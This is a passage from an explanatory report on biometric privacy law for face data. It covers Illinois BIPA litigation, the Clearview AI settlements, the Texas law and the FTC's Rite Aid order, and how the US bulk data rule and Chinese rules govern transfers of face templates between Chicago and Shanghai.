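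The eyewear company Gunnar Optiks relied instead on BIPA's exclusion of data that a company captures from a patient in a health care setting, or collects for treatment under the federal health privacy law. Gunnar said its glasses relieved eye strain. An Illinois appeals court rejected the patient argument in 2024 because someone trying on non-prescription sunglasses online is not a patient, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Privacy Law Doesn’t Include Nonprescription Eyewear* (2024). A federal judge accepted the treatment argument, but the Seventh Circuit revived the suit on 10 July 2026. The court said that the feature showed customers how the glasses looked, and that "better-appearing glasses are not medical treatment" (FindLaw, *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC*). It left open whether evidence might show that the tool helped prescription glasses fit.

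Gunnar did not dispute that BIPA covered its face data, but another company might, with some support from a 2024 decision. In a case against Meta, the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled that BIPA covers only data that can identify someone. Under that test, BIPA would clearly cover a template for face login but might not cover a rough map of where someone's nose and ears are. The Seventh Circuit does not have to follow the decision.

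The skin-age app is a harder case than virtual try-on. It estimates an age from the picture itself, and BIPA expressly excludes photographs. A plaintiff would argue that the software already scans the face's geometry when it finds the eyes and mouth to straighten the face. A cautious company would get the release, since one extra screen costs far less than damages of $1,000 a user.

Moving the model to the phone also helps companies in Illinois, but only if the data stay on the phone. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. Apple's Photos app describes each face with 128 numbers. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 30 September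 2026 a judge held that such data still count as Apple's when they are stored encrypted in its cloud, but removed one of the three groups of plaintiffs from the class action.

Illinois and China treat the same features quite differently:

| Feature | Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|
| Face login with templates on a server | BIPA applies | PIPL and the facial recognition measures apply |
| Virtual try-on that sends face geometry to the company | BIPA probably applies | PIPL applies, but probably not the measures |
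| Skin age from a selfie on a server | Unclear | PIPL applies, but not the measures |
| Skin age calculated and deleted on the phone | BIPA probably doesn't apply | Few duties, if any |
| Stored portraits with names, never scanned | BIPA doesn't apply | Probably sensitive data |

Chinese law covers more of these features, but a mistake usually costs a company less there, because it can often avoid a fine by correcting the fault. In Illinois, correcting the fault does not cancel claims that have already arisen, and people can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. If the Chongqing property company's 5,000 or more face records each belonged to a different person, the same conduct in Illinois could have cost it at least $5 million. But if its customers had signed a consent form at the door, nobody in Illinois could have used BIPA to stop the company.

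### Clearview AI in American courts

France's fines against Clearview AI remain hard to collect, but the company has had to change its business in the United States under a May 2022 settlement of a BIPA suit by the American Civil Liberties Union. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA, and requires it to offer Illinois residents an opt-out. Since then, if not earlier, its only customers have been government agencies and their contractors.

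A separate class action sought money for everyone in the database, but Clearview did not have enough, so the lawyers negotiated a payment equivalent to 23 per cent of the company, due if it was sold or went public. A court official could instead demand 17 per cent of its revenue since the settlement's approval. Each class member from Illinois would get ten shares of the payment, each member from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one.

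On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit cancelled the settlement's approval. Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, wrote for the court that nobody representing the one-share group had agreed to the split. The judges did not object in principle to paying victims with a stake in the company, or to a settlement that did not change its business model.

The split gives a rough idea of what a biometric statute is worth. People outside the four named states relied mainly on a claim of unjust enrichment, that Clearview had unfairly profited at their expense. The court called this claim speculative because Clearview had taken pictures that were already public. It also accepted that the state laws might justify unequal shares. An odd side effect of the settlement is that people who object to Clearview's face search would receive more money if the company did well.

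### Texas and the Federal Trade Commission

Texas's biometric law of 2009 also requires notice and consent before a company captures face geometry for a commercial purpose, though the consent need not be in writing. The penalty can reach $25,000 per violation. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years to settle a suit about Facebook software that recognised people in uploaded photos. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims about biometric data, location tracking and private browsing. Both settlements were larger than China's fine of about $1.2 billion on Didi, which, like Google's settlement, covered much more than faces.

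These sums show how much a determined attorney general can recover from a very large company. They are less useful for judging the risk to a Houston gym, which the state may never investigate. An Illinois gym could be sued by any member who finds a lawyer.

Since January 2026 the Texas law has exempted the training of AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. China's facial recognition measures contain a similar exemption, and in both places developers must still comply with a general privacy law.

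In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission took a different approach in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, the chain had used cameras in hundreds of shops to recognise suspected shoplifters. According to the commission's complaint, Rite Aid used poor-quality pictures, did not test the software's accuracy and generated thousands of false matches, which were more common in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Employees followed customers, accused them in front of others, and searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted an order that bans it for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms it had built from them.

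The commission treated the harm from careless use as an unfair practice, so it did not need a biometrics statute. This approach addresses false matches more directly than a consent rule, since a signed consent form would not have protected the girl. But the commission can usually act only after the harm has happened, and it has to prove each case.

### The Justice Department's bulk data rule

Unlike these laws, the Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) treat a transfer to China differently from a transfer to Canada. They took effect on 8 April 2025 and rest on emergency powers over foreign commerce, because the government is more concerned about espionage than privacy. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* calls them "effectively export controls".

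The rule names six "countries of concern": China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. China includes Hong Kong and Macao, according to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*. The limits also apply to "covered persons", such as residents of those countries, companies based there, and companies at least half owned by such residents or companies.

The limits apply to biometric data on more than 1,000 US persons, compared with 100,000 for identifiers such as names linked to social security numbers, according to Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data”*. The count covers the previous 12 months. The rule lists facial images as biometric data, but its definition concerns features used to recognise or verify someone, so selfies that an app uses only to rate skin probably don't count. The rule still covers data that have been encrypted or had names removed.

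What an American company may do then depends on the kind of deal. Suppose a photo app in Seattle holds the face templates of 5,000 American users:

- It may not sell or license them to a developer in Hangzhou. The rule calls this data brokerage and prohibits it, and the users' consent makes no difference.
- It may hire a contractor in Chengdu to work on its login system, but only under federal security requirements. Broadly, these must prevent the contractor from seeing the faces in a readable or identifiable form. The same applies to Chinese employees and to some Chinese investors.
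- It may license the templates to a company in Japan if the contract forbids that company to sell them on to a country of concern.

The department can license transactions that the rule would otherwise forbid. A separate 2024 federal statute bans data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data, including biometric data, to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The ban applies no matter how many people the data covers.

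The rule probably lets a Chinese company collect selfies directly from Americans who download its app, because data brokerage means passing on data that the recipient did not itself collect from the people concerned. The company's American subsidiary, however, could not freely share its own users' templates with the parent.

Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, and deliberate violations can lead to prison. The department held back on civil penalties until 8 July 2025 for companies trying in good faith to comply, and audit and due diligence duties began that October. Its programme overview lists guidance and deadlines but no penalties, so companies have little evidence of how strictly it will apply the rule.

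### Moving faces in each direction

Suppose the French company from the earlier examples opens a subsidiary in Chicago. Its Shanghai and Chicago offices each want to send the other their local users' data so that the other can help run the app:

| Data | Shanghai to Chicago | Chicago to Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 names and phone numbers | No route needed | Below the federal limit |
| 50 face templates | Standard contract or certification | Below the federal limit |
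| 1,500 face templates | Standard contract or certification | Only under the federal security requirements |
| 12,000 face templates | Security assessment | Only under the federal security requirements |
| 1,500 face templates, for sale to another company | Standard contract or certification, and separate consent | Prohibited |

The Shanghai office has to deal with the regulator from the first template, but it can usually get permission to send the data in readable form. The Chicago office can send up to 1,000 people's templates in 12 months without a federal restriction. Above that, it still does not have to wait for an official decision, but its Shanghai colleagues are not allowed to see recognisable faces. An engineer in Shanghai could not then examine the pictures to find out why the login fails.

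State law also applies to transfers too small to reach the federal limit. If its users live in Illinois, the Chicago office needs their consent before it discloses even one template to the Shanghai company, and it may not sell any templates.

China's export limits apply whether the templates go to Chicago or Paris, while the American rule does not restrict most transfers to Paris. Both countries' limits would still apply to transfers to a server in Hong Kong. China treats Hong Kong as abroad, so sending templates there from Shanghai would require an export route. The United States treats it as part of China, so sending them from Chicago would face the same limits as sending them to the mainland.

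Both countries exempt some staff data. If a Chicago engineer regularly visits the Shanghai laboratory, her employer may be able to use the American exemption for routine administration within a corporate group. China's staff exemption may similarly cover an engineer who travels from Shanghai to Chicago.

A single worldwide database of faces would run into both countries' restrictions on data transfers. China would treat every Chinese template that Chicago staff could open as an export, and once the database held more than 1,000 American faces, Shanghai staff could not have ordinary access to them. The company could instead keep two databases and let each office open only its own.
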